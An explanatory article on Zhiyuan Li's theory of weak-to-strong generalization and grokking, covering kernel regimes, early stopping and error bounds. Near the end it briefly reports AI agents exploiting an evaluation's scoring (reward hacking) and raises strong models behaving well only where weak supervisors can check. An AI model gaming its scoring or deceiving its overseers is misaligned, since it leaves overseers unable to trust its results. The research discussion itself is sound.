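# Zhiyuan Li's theory of weak-to-strong generalization and grokking

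## Zhiyuan Li's career and the ideas his results rest on

Zhiyuan Li is a machine-learning theorist who has worked on weak-to-strong generalization and grokking. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a large network (the student) learns only from a small network's labels and becomes more accurate than the small network (the teacher). In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (2025), Li, Marko Medvedev, Kaifeng Lyu and others proved that this can happen if training stops early enough. Grokking occurs when a network fits its training data quickly, fails on new data for a long time, and then switches abruptly to a solution that also works on new data. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), Li, Lyu, Jin and others proved that this happens in some networks.

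Li studied computer science in the Yao Class, a selective undergraduate programme at Tsinghua University, and completed his PhD at Princeton in 2022 under Sanjeev Arora, who remains a frequent coauthor. After a year as a postdoc with Tengyu Ma at Stanford, he joined the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) as an assistant professor in September 2023. He was visiting faculty at Google Research until April 2026, and on 2 October 2026 he announced that he was on leave at Meta Superintelligence Labs. His recent grants are for basic theory. In September 2025 Li, Arora and Wei Hu received $3 million from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to study how language models combine skills. In May 2026 he won a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation to study how the best way to train a network depends on its architecture. He puts the award at $600,000, but the foundation's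 *CAREER* listing shows $349,963, which may be a first instalment.

Li has said little in public about the risks of AI. His clearest remarks are in TTIC's *Research Highlight*, a profile that explains why he works on weak-to-strong generalization. Machine learning has traditionally assumed a supervisor who knows more than the model, such as a person labelling photographs. As AI systems pass their supervisors in ability, Li said, "humans have become 'weak supervisors.'" He applied this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of having people rank a model's answers to the same prompt and then training the model to give answers like those ranked higher. The rankings are useful only if people can tell which answer is better, and Li expects them to be less useful for models that are more capable than the people ranking their answers.

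TTIC profiled Li because he and Arora had jointly won one of OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants in April 2024. According to TTIC, 2,700 people applied and 50 received funding. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announcement describes a $10 million programme in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and lists weak-to-strong generalization first among its research directions. OpenAI had already run experiments in which a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, and the stronger model usually did better than its supervisor. Li noted that plain training on the weak labels had still not been enough, and said he aimed to develop a theory of the effect and better algorithms. TTIC also writes in the profile that superintelligence could arrive within a decade, much as OpenAI had written, but Li gives no forecast and proposes no policy, and the talks on his CV are all technical.

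### How training settles on one solution

A modern network has far more weights, the numbers that training adjusts, than it has training examples. Many settings of the weights therefore fit the examples perfectly but give different answers on other inputs. For example, a multiplication table with rows and columns headed 2 and 1 might have three visible cells (4, 2 and 2) and a hidden cell for 1 × 1. A table with 0 in the hidden cell matches the visible cells as well as a table with the correct 1. Because both answers fit the data, the one a network learns depends on the training procedure. Theorists call a procedure's tendency to reach one kind of solution its implicit bias.

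Models are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights θ a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss L(θ), a measure of error on the training data. Li and his coauthors often study gradient flow instead, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). This makes time continuous, so they can use calculus, but real training takes finite, noisy steps and follows the path only approximately.

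Many training runs add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The loss becomes L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is a small constant. On its own, the penalty would shrink every weight exponentially at rate λ. Among weights that fit the data perfectly, the loss is now lowest for those with the smallest ‖θ‖². Lyu and colleagues analysed table-completion problems of this kind by writing the table as UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V are square matrices of weights. In the small table above, putting 0 in the hidden cell requires weights whose squares add up to at least about 5.66. Putting 1 there requires only 5, the lowest total for any value. So weight decay, given long enough, should lead to the right answer.

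Early in training, the starting point matters more. Suppose U and V both begin as 100 times the identity matrix, so that they cancel and every cell of the table starts at 0. Raising one weight from 100 to 100.01 and lowering its counterpart from 100 to 99.99 puts 4 in the top left cell, since 100.01² − 99.99² = 4. These changes are so small that the network stays very close to the linear approximation at its starting weights, in which each weight has a fixed effect on each output. In that approximation, correcting a visible cell doesn't change the hidden one, which stays at 0, so the network fits all its data without learning anything about multiplication.

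In this phase, called the kernel regime, the network behaves like a predictor with a fixed kernel, which measures how similar any two inputs are. Such a predictor combines the training labels according to how similar a new input is to each training input. In the table, the hidden cell has similarity zero to all the visible ones, so the prediction for it is 0. As weight decay shrinks the large starting weights, fitting the data requires proportionally bigger changes to them, and the linear approximation eventually fails. The network then enters the rich regime, in which its features (the quantities it computes from an input on the way to an answer) change during training, and it can reach the solution with smaller weights. Lyu and colleagues' proof of grokking relies on this change of regime.

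### Networks of infinite width

This similarity measure is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. The NTK of two inputs, x and x′, is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on x and x′ with respect to all its weights. It is large when a change of weights that raises the output on x also raises it on x′.

A short calculation shows why this quantity governs training. Let u be the list of the network's outputs on the n training inputs and y the list of correct labels. Under gradient flow on the squared error, the outputs obey

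du/dt = −H(t)(u − y),

where H(t) is the n × n table of gradient inner products at time t. In an ordinary network H(t) moves as the weights move, and the equation is hard to solve. As the layers get wider, though, each weight needs to move less in proportion to its size, and in the limit H(t) stays at its starting value. The randomness of the starting weights averages out as well, which leaves a fixed matrix H\*. The equation is then linear, and training to the end gives f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(H\*)⁻¹y, where k(x) lists the similarities of x to the training inputs. Statisticians have long known this formula as kernel regression. An infinitely wide network, trained in full, reduces to a method that involves no network at all.

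Li helped to make this exact while still a doctoral student. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proved that, with high probability, a fully trained network of large but finite width agrees with the kernel formula on a given test input to within any chosen tolerance. Earlier proofs had covered only the infinite limit and a finite training time. The paper also showed how to compute the kernel for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image and were then the standard design for image tasks. Others had thought the exact calculation infeasible when the network also pools its features over the image, and had estimated the kernel by random sampling. The new algorithm worked layer by layer and was fast enough for all of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

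The best kernel, which corresponds to an 11-layer network with pooling, classified 77.43 percent of the test images correctly, about 10 percentage points above the previous record for a fixed kernel. The ordinary finite network with the same design reached 82.92 percent, in a comparison that left out data augmentation and batch normalization, two common aids to training. The gap between kernel and network varied a good deal with the design, though people usually cite only this difference of 5 to 6 points. Without pooling, the kernel led by 65.52 percent to 60.20 with four layers but trailed by more than 11 points with 21.

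Arora and colleagues drew the modest conclusion that finite width has benefits the infinite limit misses, and that theory confined to the kernel regime probably cannot fully explain the success of deep learning. Seven years later, the result is mostly of historical interest as a benchmark. Theorists still use fixed-kernel models because they are solvable. Medvedev and colleagues' theorem uses an even simpler network, a two-layer random feature network. Its first layer is random and never changes, so training changes only the output weights and the features stay fixed at any width. The same model was still in use in October 2026, in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026).

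### Symmetry and the amount of data

Implicit bias also helps explain why convolutional networks learn images from fewer examples than fully connected ones, in which every unit connects to every input. A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional network by setting the unneeded connections to zero and making the remaining weights repeat. Since both can represent the same solution, the usual explanation that convolution suits images better is not enough, and the difference must come from which solution training reaches. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) turned this into a theorem in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, presented at ICLR in 2021. Their proof uses only the symmetry of training, so it doesn't have to follow the course of training.

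A learning algorithm is equivariant under a set of transformations if, for every transformation g in the set, training on the pairs (g(xᵢ), yᵢ) and predicting at g(x) gives the same answer as training on (xᵢ, yᵢ) and predicting at x. If the algorithm is random, the two answers must have the same distribution. Gradient descent on a fully connected network is equivariant under rotations, provided the starting weights are Gaussian. In linear regression, for example, if we rotate every input and the starting weights in the same way, each gradient step produces the rotated version of the weights it would have produced before, so the predictions stay the same. Gaussian starting weights are as likely as their rotated copy, so rotating the inputs alone doesn't change the distribution of the predictions. In a deeper network, the same argument applies to each unit of the first layer, and it still holds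 with momentum, changing step sizes and weight decay. It fails for convolutional networks because rotating the list of pixel values scrambles which pixels are neighbours.

Equivariance can increase the amount of data an algorithm needs, which Li and colleagues first showed on a toy task. Each input is a list of d numbers, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. Adding up the list always gives the right label. But a rotation-equivariant algorithm can use only the inner products between the new input and the training inputs, since those are all that a rotation leaves unchanged. After fewer than d/2 examples, at least half of the possible new inputs have their nonzero entry in a position that never came up in training, so their inner products with the training inputs are all zero. The algorithm must treat +1 and −1 in such a position alike, so it is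 wrong half the time there, and its overall error is at least one quarter.

For the main theorem they chose a task with 2d independent Gaussian numbers as input, where the label indicates whether the squares of the first d add up to more than the squares of the last d. Rotating the inputs doesn't change their distribution, so rotating the task changes only the labelling rule. An equivariant algorithm that can learn this one rule can therefore learn every rotated copy from the same number of examples. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d−1)/2 degrees of freedom, and the number of appreciably different copies grows exponentially in that quantity. The inputs carry no information about which copy is the true one, and each label carries at most one bit, so picking out the right rule takes on the order of d² labels. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, that would be millions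 of labels, up to a constant factor that the theorem leaves open.

A two-layer convolutional network needs a number of examples that depends on the desired accuracy and not on d. The task suits this network, which pools each half of the input separately and so has only a handful of weights to learn. The theorem therefore proves that a gap exists but doesn't give its size for ordinary image recognition. Li and colleagues also tested a version of the task on real photographs, asking whether an image's first colour channel was stronger than its second, and convolutional networks consistently did better there too.

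Adam and AdaGrad, two training methods that adapt the step size for each weight separately, break the rotational symmetry. On a fully connected network they are still equivariant under reordering of the inputs, but this weaker symmetry gives a weaker bound. In the task used for this bound, each input is a row of d pixels with two lit, and the label depends on whether the lit pixels are adjacent or have one dark pixel between them. After a few examples, most pixels have never been lit. Some reordering of those pixels leaves the training set unchanged but turns an adjacent pair into a separated one, so the algorithm has to treat the two pairs alike. Li and colleagues showed that any algorithm with this symmetry needs at least d/10 examples to reduce its expected error to a quarter. A convolutional network that fits the training data needs only nine examples to classify every case correctly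 with 99 percent probability.

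## A large student trained on a small teacher's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used small pretrained language models to stand in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned these models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and then fine-tuned much larger models on those labels alone. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, so the "GPT-2 teacher" in later accounts was a small relative of GPT-4 with roughly GPT-2's ability.

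They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR). This is the student's gain over its teacher, divided by the gain over the teacher that the same student makes when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 70 percent, and the student trained on correct labels 80 percent, the PGR is 0.5.

Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language-classification datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between its GPT-2-level teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. On chess puzzles, the share of the gap recovered (PGR) was near zero with the smallest teachers and fell as students got larger. On predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, the PGR was only about 10 percent. This prediction is a step in reinforcement learning from human feedback, so Burns and colleagues concluded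 that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further work. An extra loss term that rewards the student for being confident even when it disagrees with its teacher raised the PGR on the language datasets to nearly 80 percent, but none of the fixes they tried worked in every setting.

Burns and colleagues also noticed that large students often improved and then got worse within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language datasets and 5 on the ChatGPT task, but finding that point required using the true labels, which they called cheating.

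### Two networks that differ only in width

GPT-4 knows a great deal from pretraining that its teacher doesn't, which might be the whole explanation. Medvedev and colleagues therefore asked whether a student can win through size alone. Their teacher and student are both random feature networks with the output

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ σ(⟨uᵢ, x⟩),

where the uᵢ are the fixed first-layer weights and the wᵢ are the trained output weights. The function σ is either the identity, which makes the network linear, or the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero.

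The teacher has few units and trains on unlimited true labels until its mean squared error is as low as those units allow, so it errs only because it is narrow. The student is infinitely wide in the proofs. Its output weights start at zero and train by gradient flow on unlimited examples labeled by the teacher, until a chosen stopping time.

The student is wide enough to copy the teacher exactly, including its mistakes, and would do so if trained forever. It can outperform the teacher only because it learns some parts of the teacher's function sooner than others. The student's kernel divides functions into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast the student learns in that direction. If the teacher's component in a direction is b, the student's component a starts at zero and follows da/dt = −λ(a − b), so by time t the student has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−λt)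 of b.

Suppose the true function has size 1 in a single direction. The teacher has 0.9 there, plus noise of squared size 0.09 in other directions, so its error is 0.1² + 0.09 = 0.10. Let λ be 1 for the signal and 0.01 for the noise, and stop the student at t = 5. By then it has learned 99.3 percent of the teacher's signal, or about 0.894, but only 4.9 percent of the noise. Its error is about 0.0112 from the signal and 0.0002 from the noise, or 0.0115 in all, roughly a ninth of the teacher's. If training continues, the student picks up the noise as well and its error climbs back to 0.10. (In grokking, by contrast, longer training helps.)

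The example also shows where the squares in the theorems below come from. A teacher that minimizes squared error gives answers uncorrelated with its error. If its squared error is L, its answers must contain 1 − L times the signal, plus noise of squared size L(1 − L). Removing all the noise leaves a squared error of L², which is 0.01 here.

### How far ahead the student can get

For ReLU networks, Medvedev and colleagues studied inputs spread evenly over a sphere and a target that is an even polynomial of fixed degree, possibly with a linear part added. They proved that the ratio of the student's error to the teacher's approaches zero as the teacher gets wider, so the PGR approaches 1. The PGR has this limit whenever the student's error vanishes faster than the teacher's, no matter how much faster. They also proved a sharper result, that the student's error is at most of order L^1.49, up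 to logarithmic factors, when the inputs have more than 200 dimensions. This result assumes Gaussian universality, meaning that the errors stay the same if Gaussian variables replace the kernel's actual eigenfunctions. Numerical tests in several settings support the assumption, but it is unproved for this network.

For linear networks, they needed no such assumption to reach a student error of L², where L is the teacher's error. The target in that theorem depends only on the first few input coordinates, and the variance of the inputs drops sharply after those. This drop creates a period in training when the student has learned almost all of the signal and almost none of the noise. One version of the theorem keeps the teacher's error constant as the networks grow, which is closer to practice, but it bounds the student's error only by 100L², so it guarantees an improvement only when the teacher's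 error is below 0.01.

In a simulation with 32-dimensional inputs and a linear target, a student of 16,384 ReLU units learned from teachers of 16 to 256 units. The student's lowest error followed 1.18 × L^1.85, where L is the teacher's error, so the proved exponent of 1.49 seemed too pessimistic.

Deborah Oliveira and Elliot Paquette later confirmed this in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. They derived formulas for both errors and obtained the full square for ReLU networks, under a similar universality assumption. Their target is a single spherical harmonic, the sphere's equivalent of a pure tone. The student learns harmonics of high degree more slowly than those of low degree.

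When a target mixes components of different degrees, the student's best error can be larger than the square of the teacher's. Oliveira and Paquette combined a large component of degree two with a very small one of degree four, in d dimensions, with a teacher of d⁵ units. The teacher can learn both components, and with either one alone the student could reach the squared error. But by the time the student has learned the small component, it has also begun to fit the teacher's noise. The teacher's error is of order d⁻³ and the best student's is of order d⁻⁵, which is the teacher's error raised to the power 5/3. If the teacher has only d³ units, too few to represent the degree-four component, and that component is somewhat larger, no stopping time improves on the teacher by more than a constant factor, because early stopping can remove noise the teacher added but can't restore what the teacher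 missed.

Squaring the teacher's error also changes the scaling law, the rate at which error falls as a model grows. If the teacher's error falls as 1/mᵃ with its width m, the student's falls as 1/m²ᵃ. Oliveira and Paquette cite a related paper from March 2026, *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*. In it, Wu, Chen, Misiakiewicz and Mondelli showed that weak-to-strong training also improves the scaling law when training penalizes large weights. Ildiz and colleagues earlier found no such improvement in a different regression model, so the benefit depends on the set-up.

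### A floor on the student's error

Medvedev and colleagues also proved that the student's error can't be much smaller than the square of the teacher's error. Their proof relies on a property they call shrinkage optimality, which means that multiplying all of a predictor's outputs by the same number between 0 and 1 cannot improve its fit to its training labels. The least-squares teacher has this property, and so does any student that starts from zero and follows gradient flow on fixed features, no matter when training stops.

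The floor then follows from geometry. Treat each predictor as a point, with squared distance as the error. Put the predictor that always answers 0 at the origin and the truth at distance 1. Shrinkage optimality places the teacher inside the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to the truth, and the student inside the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to the teacher. If the teacher's error is L, the student's error is at least

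(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4.

This floor is about 0.009 for L = 0.1, 0.19 for L = 0.5 and 0.65 for L = 0.9. Since always answering 0 gives an error of 1, a teacher that has learned almost nothing cannot produce a good student. The floor holds for any features in the two networks, including pretrained student features, as long as the student's output weights start from zero.

Burns and colleagues improved their chess results with a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next. In Medvedev and colleagues' setting, the floor for a chain of any length is somewhat lower, at (1 − √(1 − L))², which is about 0.003, 0.09 and 0.47 for the same three teachers.

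*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) seems to contradict this. It proves that a teacher whose accuracy approaches 50 percent can produce a student whose accuracy approaches 100 percent. The results differ mainly because Wu and Sahai measure classification error instead of squared error. A student that always outputs 0.01 times the truth has a squared error of 0.98, but the sign of its answer is always right. In their model, accuracy equals 1/2 + arctan(r)/π, where r is the ratio of signal to noise in the output. A nearly random teacher can have a faint signal, and the student succeeds by raising r, even if its outputs are small.

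Wu and Sahai's student also has better features than its teacher, which give the true direction more weight. Medvedev and colleagues proved their gains for networks whose features come from the same distribution, but their floor on the student's error holds for any features, so better features alone would not get a student below it. Wu and Sahai's student trains on a finite set of hard yes-or-no labels and fits every one of them, with no early stopping. It still generalizes because the teacher's errors end up spread thinly over a huge number of unimportant directions, which is called benign overfitting. With too few weak labels, the student guesses at random too. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows more generally that a student can fit all the weak labels and still do well if whatever the teacher failed to capture barely shows up in the student's main features.

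### Students whose features change

The theorems so far keep the features fixed, but fine-tuning a language model changes them. Burns and colleagues measured this change with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from a model's internal features. Probes trained on true labels averaged 72 percent accuracy on the original models and 78 percent after the models were fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning had made the right answer easier to extract from the features, even though the weak labels were often wrong.

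*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a student whose features change during training can learn what its teacher can't represent. The inputs contain easy signals, hard signals and noise, much as a photograph of a dog might show its face, its tail and some grass. The teacher, a linear convolutional network, can only guess when an input has hard signals alone. But many inputs have both kinds, and the teacher labels these correctly from the easy signal. The student, a nonlinear convolutional network, learns the hard signal from the same examples. This result relies on easy and hard signals often occurring together, so it doesn't conflict with Oliveira and Paquette's.

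Whether early stopping matters in this model depends on the amount of data. Oh and colleagues ran a simulation with a teacher that was 85 percent accurate. With 75 examples, the student fitted all the teacher's labels and did no better than the teacher. With 2,000, it again fitted all the labels but was more accurate than the teacher. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training, then got worse as it learned the wrong labels. They proved the early success but only observed the decline. On altered images of handwritten digits, the gain was at most about 2.4 percentage points and varied considerably between runs.

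Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, added pretraining to the theory. Their student starts with several skills, and the feature for one task has already been narrowed down to a subspace of s dimensions, with s much smaller than the full input dimension d. A teacher specialized in that task scores inputs that the student generates. The student then learns the feature in about s^1.5 steps, regardless of d, and keeps its other skills. In their simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, neurons for the target task reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right feature, while those for another task stayed at about 1.

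The theorem requires a teacher that is already accurate, and the teacher's error limits how good the student's alignment can get. Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it gains the new feature without losing its other skills. They don't show that it becomes more accurate than its teacher on the task being taught, and they don't analyse the output layer.

### From narrow teachers to human supervisors

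Burns and colleagues wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. The theorems only partly apply to that case, and pretraining is one reason. A student that fine-tunes its output weights from a pretrained starting point isn't shrinkage optimal, so the floor doesn't apply to it. A student that starts out better than its teacher can finish better by any margin. Medvedev and colleagues give the example of a Chinese speaker being taught to pronounce Chinese colleagues' names by someone who speaks no Chinese. But they prove nothing about when such a student will finish better, and training on bad labels can also make a good student worse. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports that strong models fine-tuned on weak models' outputs learned to reproduce the weak models' mistakes. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong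 Generalization* (2026) argues that pretraining is what makes the effect work on complex real tasks, where a randomly initialized student often gets stuck.

The kind of error matters more, I would argue if this were an essay, than any of the exponents.

The theorems cover errors that come from a lack of capacity, which end up in directions the student learns slowly. Human errors also come from bias and shared misconceptions, which may be easy to learn. If the noise in the worked example had the same eigenvalue as the signal, λ = 1, the student would learn both at the same rate. Its error at t = 5 would be 0.10, and no other stopping time would give it a lower error than the teacher's.

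Burns and colleagues had a similar worry about their own experiments. The larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than the smaller ones did, but future models may copy human mistakes easily because they will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. The theorems also assume a student that only fits its labels. They don't cover one that behaves well only where its supervisor can check, a possibility that Yang and colleagues raised in a 2025 paper on whether strong models may deceive weak ones.

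Choosing when to stop training is also difficult. In the simulations, Medvedev and colleagues found the best time by comparing the student with the truth. In the theorems, the time depends on which directions contain the target. Oliveira and Paquette's results make the choice a little easier, because a range of stopping times gives a large improvement if the teacher can learn every part of the target. But a supervisor would still need to know roughly how complex the truth is. When Burns and colleagues used the weak labels to decide when to stop, the PGR on the language datasets was 10 points lower than when they used the true labels.

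Recent experiments on language models also depend on true labels. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters taught one with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 after five more days, costing about $18,000. But the agents could submit their attempts to an evaluation server, and computing a PGR requires true labels. Anthropic also found that the agents exploited the scoring in ways it had not foreseen. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

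The theorems also assume that the student gets the same kind of inputs in training and in use. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested text classification without that assumption. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels gave a PGR of 11 percent for a Llama student with 8 billion parameters and 30 percent for a Qwen student with 7 billion. RAVEN, a method that uses three weak teachers, raised these to 75 and 86 percent, while an ordinary ensemble of three teachers did no better than a single one. The gaps to be recovered were only 4 to 4.5 percentage points of accuracy, so Llama's PGR of 75 percent corresponds to an improvement from 68.2 to 71.1 percent.

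## Why some networks generalize long after fitting their training data

Modular addition is the standard example of grokking. The task is to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 97, there are 9,409 possible pairs. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on 40 percent of them and tested it on the rest. Within a million steps, the network reached 100 percent accuracy on the training pairs, but its accuracy on the other pairs was still close to chance. Its test accuracy jumped to 100 percent only after about ten times as many steps.

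The jump in test accuracy came later when Lyu and colleagues started from larger weights or used less weight decay, though too much weight decay eventually ruined the fit to the training data. Ziming Liu and colleagues had already used large starting weights and small weight decay to induce grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews. They suggested that a network generalizes once its weights shrink into a certain size range. This can't be the full explanation, because in many common networks, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which answer gets the highest score. In these networks, large weights can represent every classifier that small ones can, so Lyu and colleagues looked for the cause in how the weights change during training.

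### How shrinking weights end the kernel regime

The proof covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies every output by c^L, for a fixed degree L. For a two-layer network, L is usually 2. Training starts from αθ₀, where α is a large number and θ₀ is a list of weights that makes every output zero.

Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the weights exponentially, so at time t their scale is about s = α·exp(−λt). Write the weights as s(θ₀ + δ), where δ is the change in their direction. The output on an input x is then

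s^L f(θ₀ + δ; x) ≈ s^L ⟨∇f(θ₀; x), δ⟩.

If s is 100 and L is 2, the factor in front is 10,000, so a δ of about one ten-thousandth is enough to fit labels of ordinary size. For such a small δ, the linear approximation is very accurate, and the network behaves like a kernel predictor. Earlier proofs about the kernel regime assumed that the weights barely move. Here the weights can shrink to a small fraction of their starting size, but the network stays in the kernel regime because their direction hardly changes.

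The approximation fails when s falls to about 1, at time (1/λ) ln α, and the network enters the rich regime, the late phase of training. In regression, training then moves towards the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the data. In yes-or-no classification, it moves towards the maximum-margin solution. The margin on a training example is the output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1, so a correct answer has a positive margin, which grows with the network's confidence. The maximum-margin solution makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Only weights with the same sum of squares are compared, because larger weights would inflate every margin.

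The change is sharp because s shrinks exponentially. For any α, s takes about 2.3/λ units of time to fall from 10 to 1, while the wait before that grows with ln α. Lyu and colleagues proved that for any fixed margin, such as 1 percent, a network with large enough α is still a kernel predictor at 99 percent of the switch time and gets close to a late-phase solution by 101 percent. The required α can be enormous. It would have to be 10^100 for s to still be 10 at 99 percent of the switch time.

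The theorem also requires a smooth network, which rules out ReLU and therefore the network in the modular-addition run. It describes gradient flow, not training with finite steps. It guarantees only that training approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum, which some poor solutions also satisfy. The theorem establishes a sharp change in implicit bias, but whether test accuracy also jumps depends on the data and on which of these points training reaches.

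### A multiplication table, a sparse rule and misgrokking

One experiment used a 97 × 97 multiplication table, scaled so that all entries were below 1, with 5 percent of the cells visible. As in the small table described earlier, the predictions for the hidden cells are 0 in the kernel regime, except for cells whose mirror image is visible. With α = 10, λ = 0.0001 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent fitted the visible cells in about ten steps, but the error on the hidden cells fell sharply only after about a million steps.

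The formula gives 10,000 × ln 10, or about 23,000 units of time, which is 230,000 steps, about a quarter of the observed delay. The theorem holds only as α grows without limit, and the omitted constants still matter at α = 10. For example, the formula would give 460,000 steps if the switch came when the weights had shrunk to 0.1 instead of 1. Lyu and colleagues also proved that gradient flow from a slightly randomized start eventually recovers such a table almost exactly, given enough visible cells, but they didn't prove that this happens near the switch time.

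Another experiment used lists of 100,000 numbers, each +1 or −1, with a label that depended on only three of them. Early in training, in the kernel regime, the network finds a solution that spreads its weight over many inputs, while the late phase favours solutions that rely on few. When a label depends on k of d inputs, standard bounds guarantee that the early solution generalizes from roughly kd examples and the best late one from roughly k² ln d. Here those figures are 300,000 and about 100, up to constant factors. With 256 examples, the network fitted its training data quickly, failed on new data for a long time and then reached 100 percent test accuracy.

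The late phase helps only if the kind of solution it leads to suits the data. Lyu and colleagues showed this by choosing a task that suits the kernel regime, with two classes separated by a wide gap along a random direction that involves all the inputs. After training on 32 examples, the same kind of network soon reached 100 percent test accuracy. Much later, while the network still fit the training data, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50 percent, no better than guessing. They called this "misgrokking".

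### Why the kernel regime fails on modular addition

These examples don't explain why so many different networks at first fail to generalize on modular addition. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, traced the failure to the symmetry of the task. They studied a two-layer network whose hidden units square their inputs, on two versions of addition modulo p. In classification, the network receives a and b and picks one of p answers, so there are p² possible examples. In regression, it receives a, b and a proposed answer c, and should output p if c is right and 0 otherwise, so there are p³ possible examples.

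Each number has its own input unit, so training is equivariant under any reordering of the numbers. As with the rotated tasks described earlier, a kernel predictor with this symmetry must learn every scrambled addition table as easily as the real one. But after n examples, its answer is a combination of n functions, one for each example, and such combinations can't approximate so many different tables unless n is at least a constant fraction of all possible examples. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that below that fraction, the expected squared error is at least half that of always answering 0. They also proved that in regression, the kernel predictor of a moderately wide network can fit its training data perfectly. These results account for the early phase of grokking, though the first doesn't give a value for the constant fraction.

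For the late phase, Mohamadi and colleagues used the size of a network's largest weight. In regression, any network that fits the training data with its largest weight close to the minimum possible needs only about 1/p of the examples to generalize. In classification, the corresponding condition is a large margin relative to the largest weight, and the fraction is about p^(−1/3). Leaving out logarithms and constants, these fractions are 1 percent and 22 percent for p = 97. They proved that suitable networks exist by building one out of sine and cosine waves.

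The evidence that training finds such networks is only experimental. Gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight reached solutions whose largest weight didn't grow with p. In both the two-layer network and a one-layer transformer, the kernel changed very little until the model had fitted its training data, and then changed drastically. Smaller starting weights could remove the gap between training and test accuracy, but they slowed training.

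The two papers do not fully prove grokking in modular addition. Lyu and colleagues' theorem shows training moving towards weights with a small sum of squares, while Mohamadi and colleagues' guarantee requires the largest weight to be small. The lower bound for classification also applies only to squared error, and a classifier can have a large squared error and still pick the right answer every time, so it is still unknown whether kernel predictors must also have low accuracy.

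### Other explanations of the delay

In Lyu and colleagues' formula, the delay in training steps is inversely proportional to the product of step size and weight decay. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) found this scaling in a grid of 7,560 small networks that learned addition modulo 23 with different step sizes and weight decays. They also found it in a grid of 1,890 transformers, which aren't homogeneous.

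Their theory offers a reason why the features change. Weight decay stops a network from fitting its labels exactly, and in a direction where the kernel has eigenvalue Λ, the share left unfitted is Lλ/(Λ + Lλ). If L is 2 and λ is 0.001, this is 0.2 percent for Λ = 1 but 50 percent for Λ = 0.002. The remaining error then strengthens the kernel in directions needed for the task. The derivation covers only one direction and assumes that the error affects the kernel at a constant rate. Pracher and colleagues also fitted the predicted boundaries between success and failure to the grid, so the match is weaker evidence than it appears.

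Pracher and colleagues point out that the scaling doesn't show that features have to change. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives the same scaling exactly for linear models, whose features are fixed. Suppose a linear model starts with a weight of 100 on an input that happens to be zero in every training example. The training data can't correct this weight, so predictions on new data stay wrong until weight decay has shrunk it. Kim lists things this doesn't explain, including the abrupt jump in test accuracy and grokking without weight decay.

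*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) relates the delay before generalization to how far the weights have to shrink. In this law, the delay is proportional to log(N₁/N₂) divided by the step size times the weight decay. N₁ is the sum of squared weights when the network first fits its training data, and N₂ is the sum when it generalizes. In ten transformer runs on modular addition, the delay averaged 1,000 steps, compared with a predicted 1,251. On another task, sparse parity, the weights grew after the network fitted its data, and none of the 15 runs had any delay. Truong and colleagues concluded that grokking requires N₁ to be larger than N₂. Their proof treats the network as roughly linear near a fitted solution, which nominally requires a width far above 2,000, but the transformers had a width of only 128.

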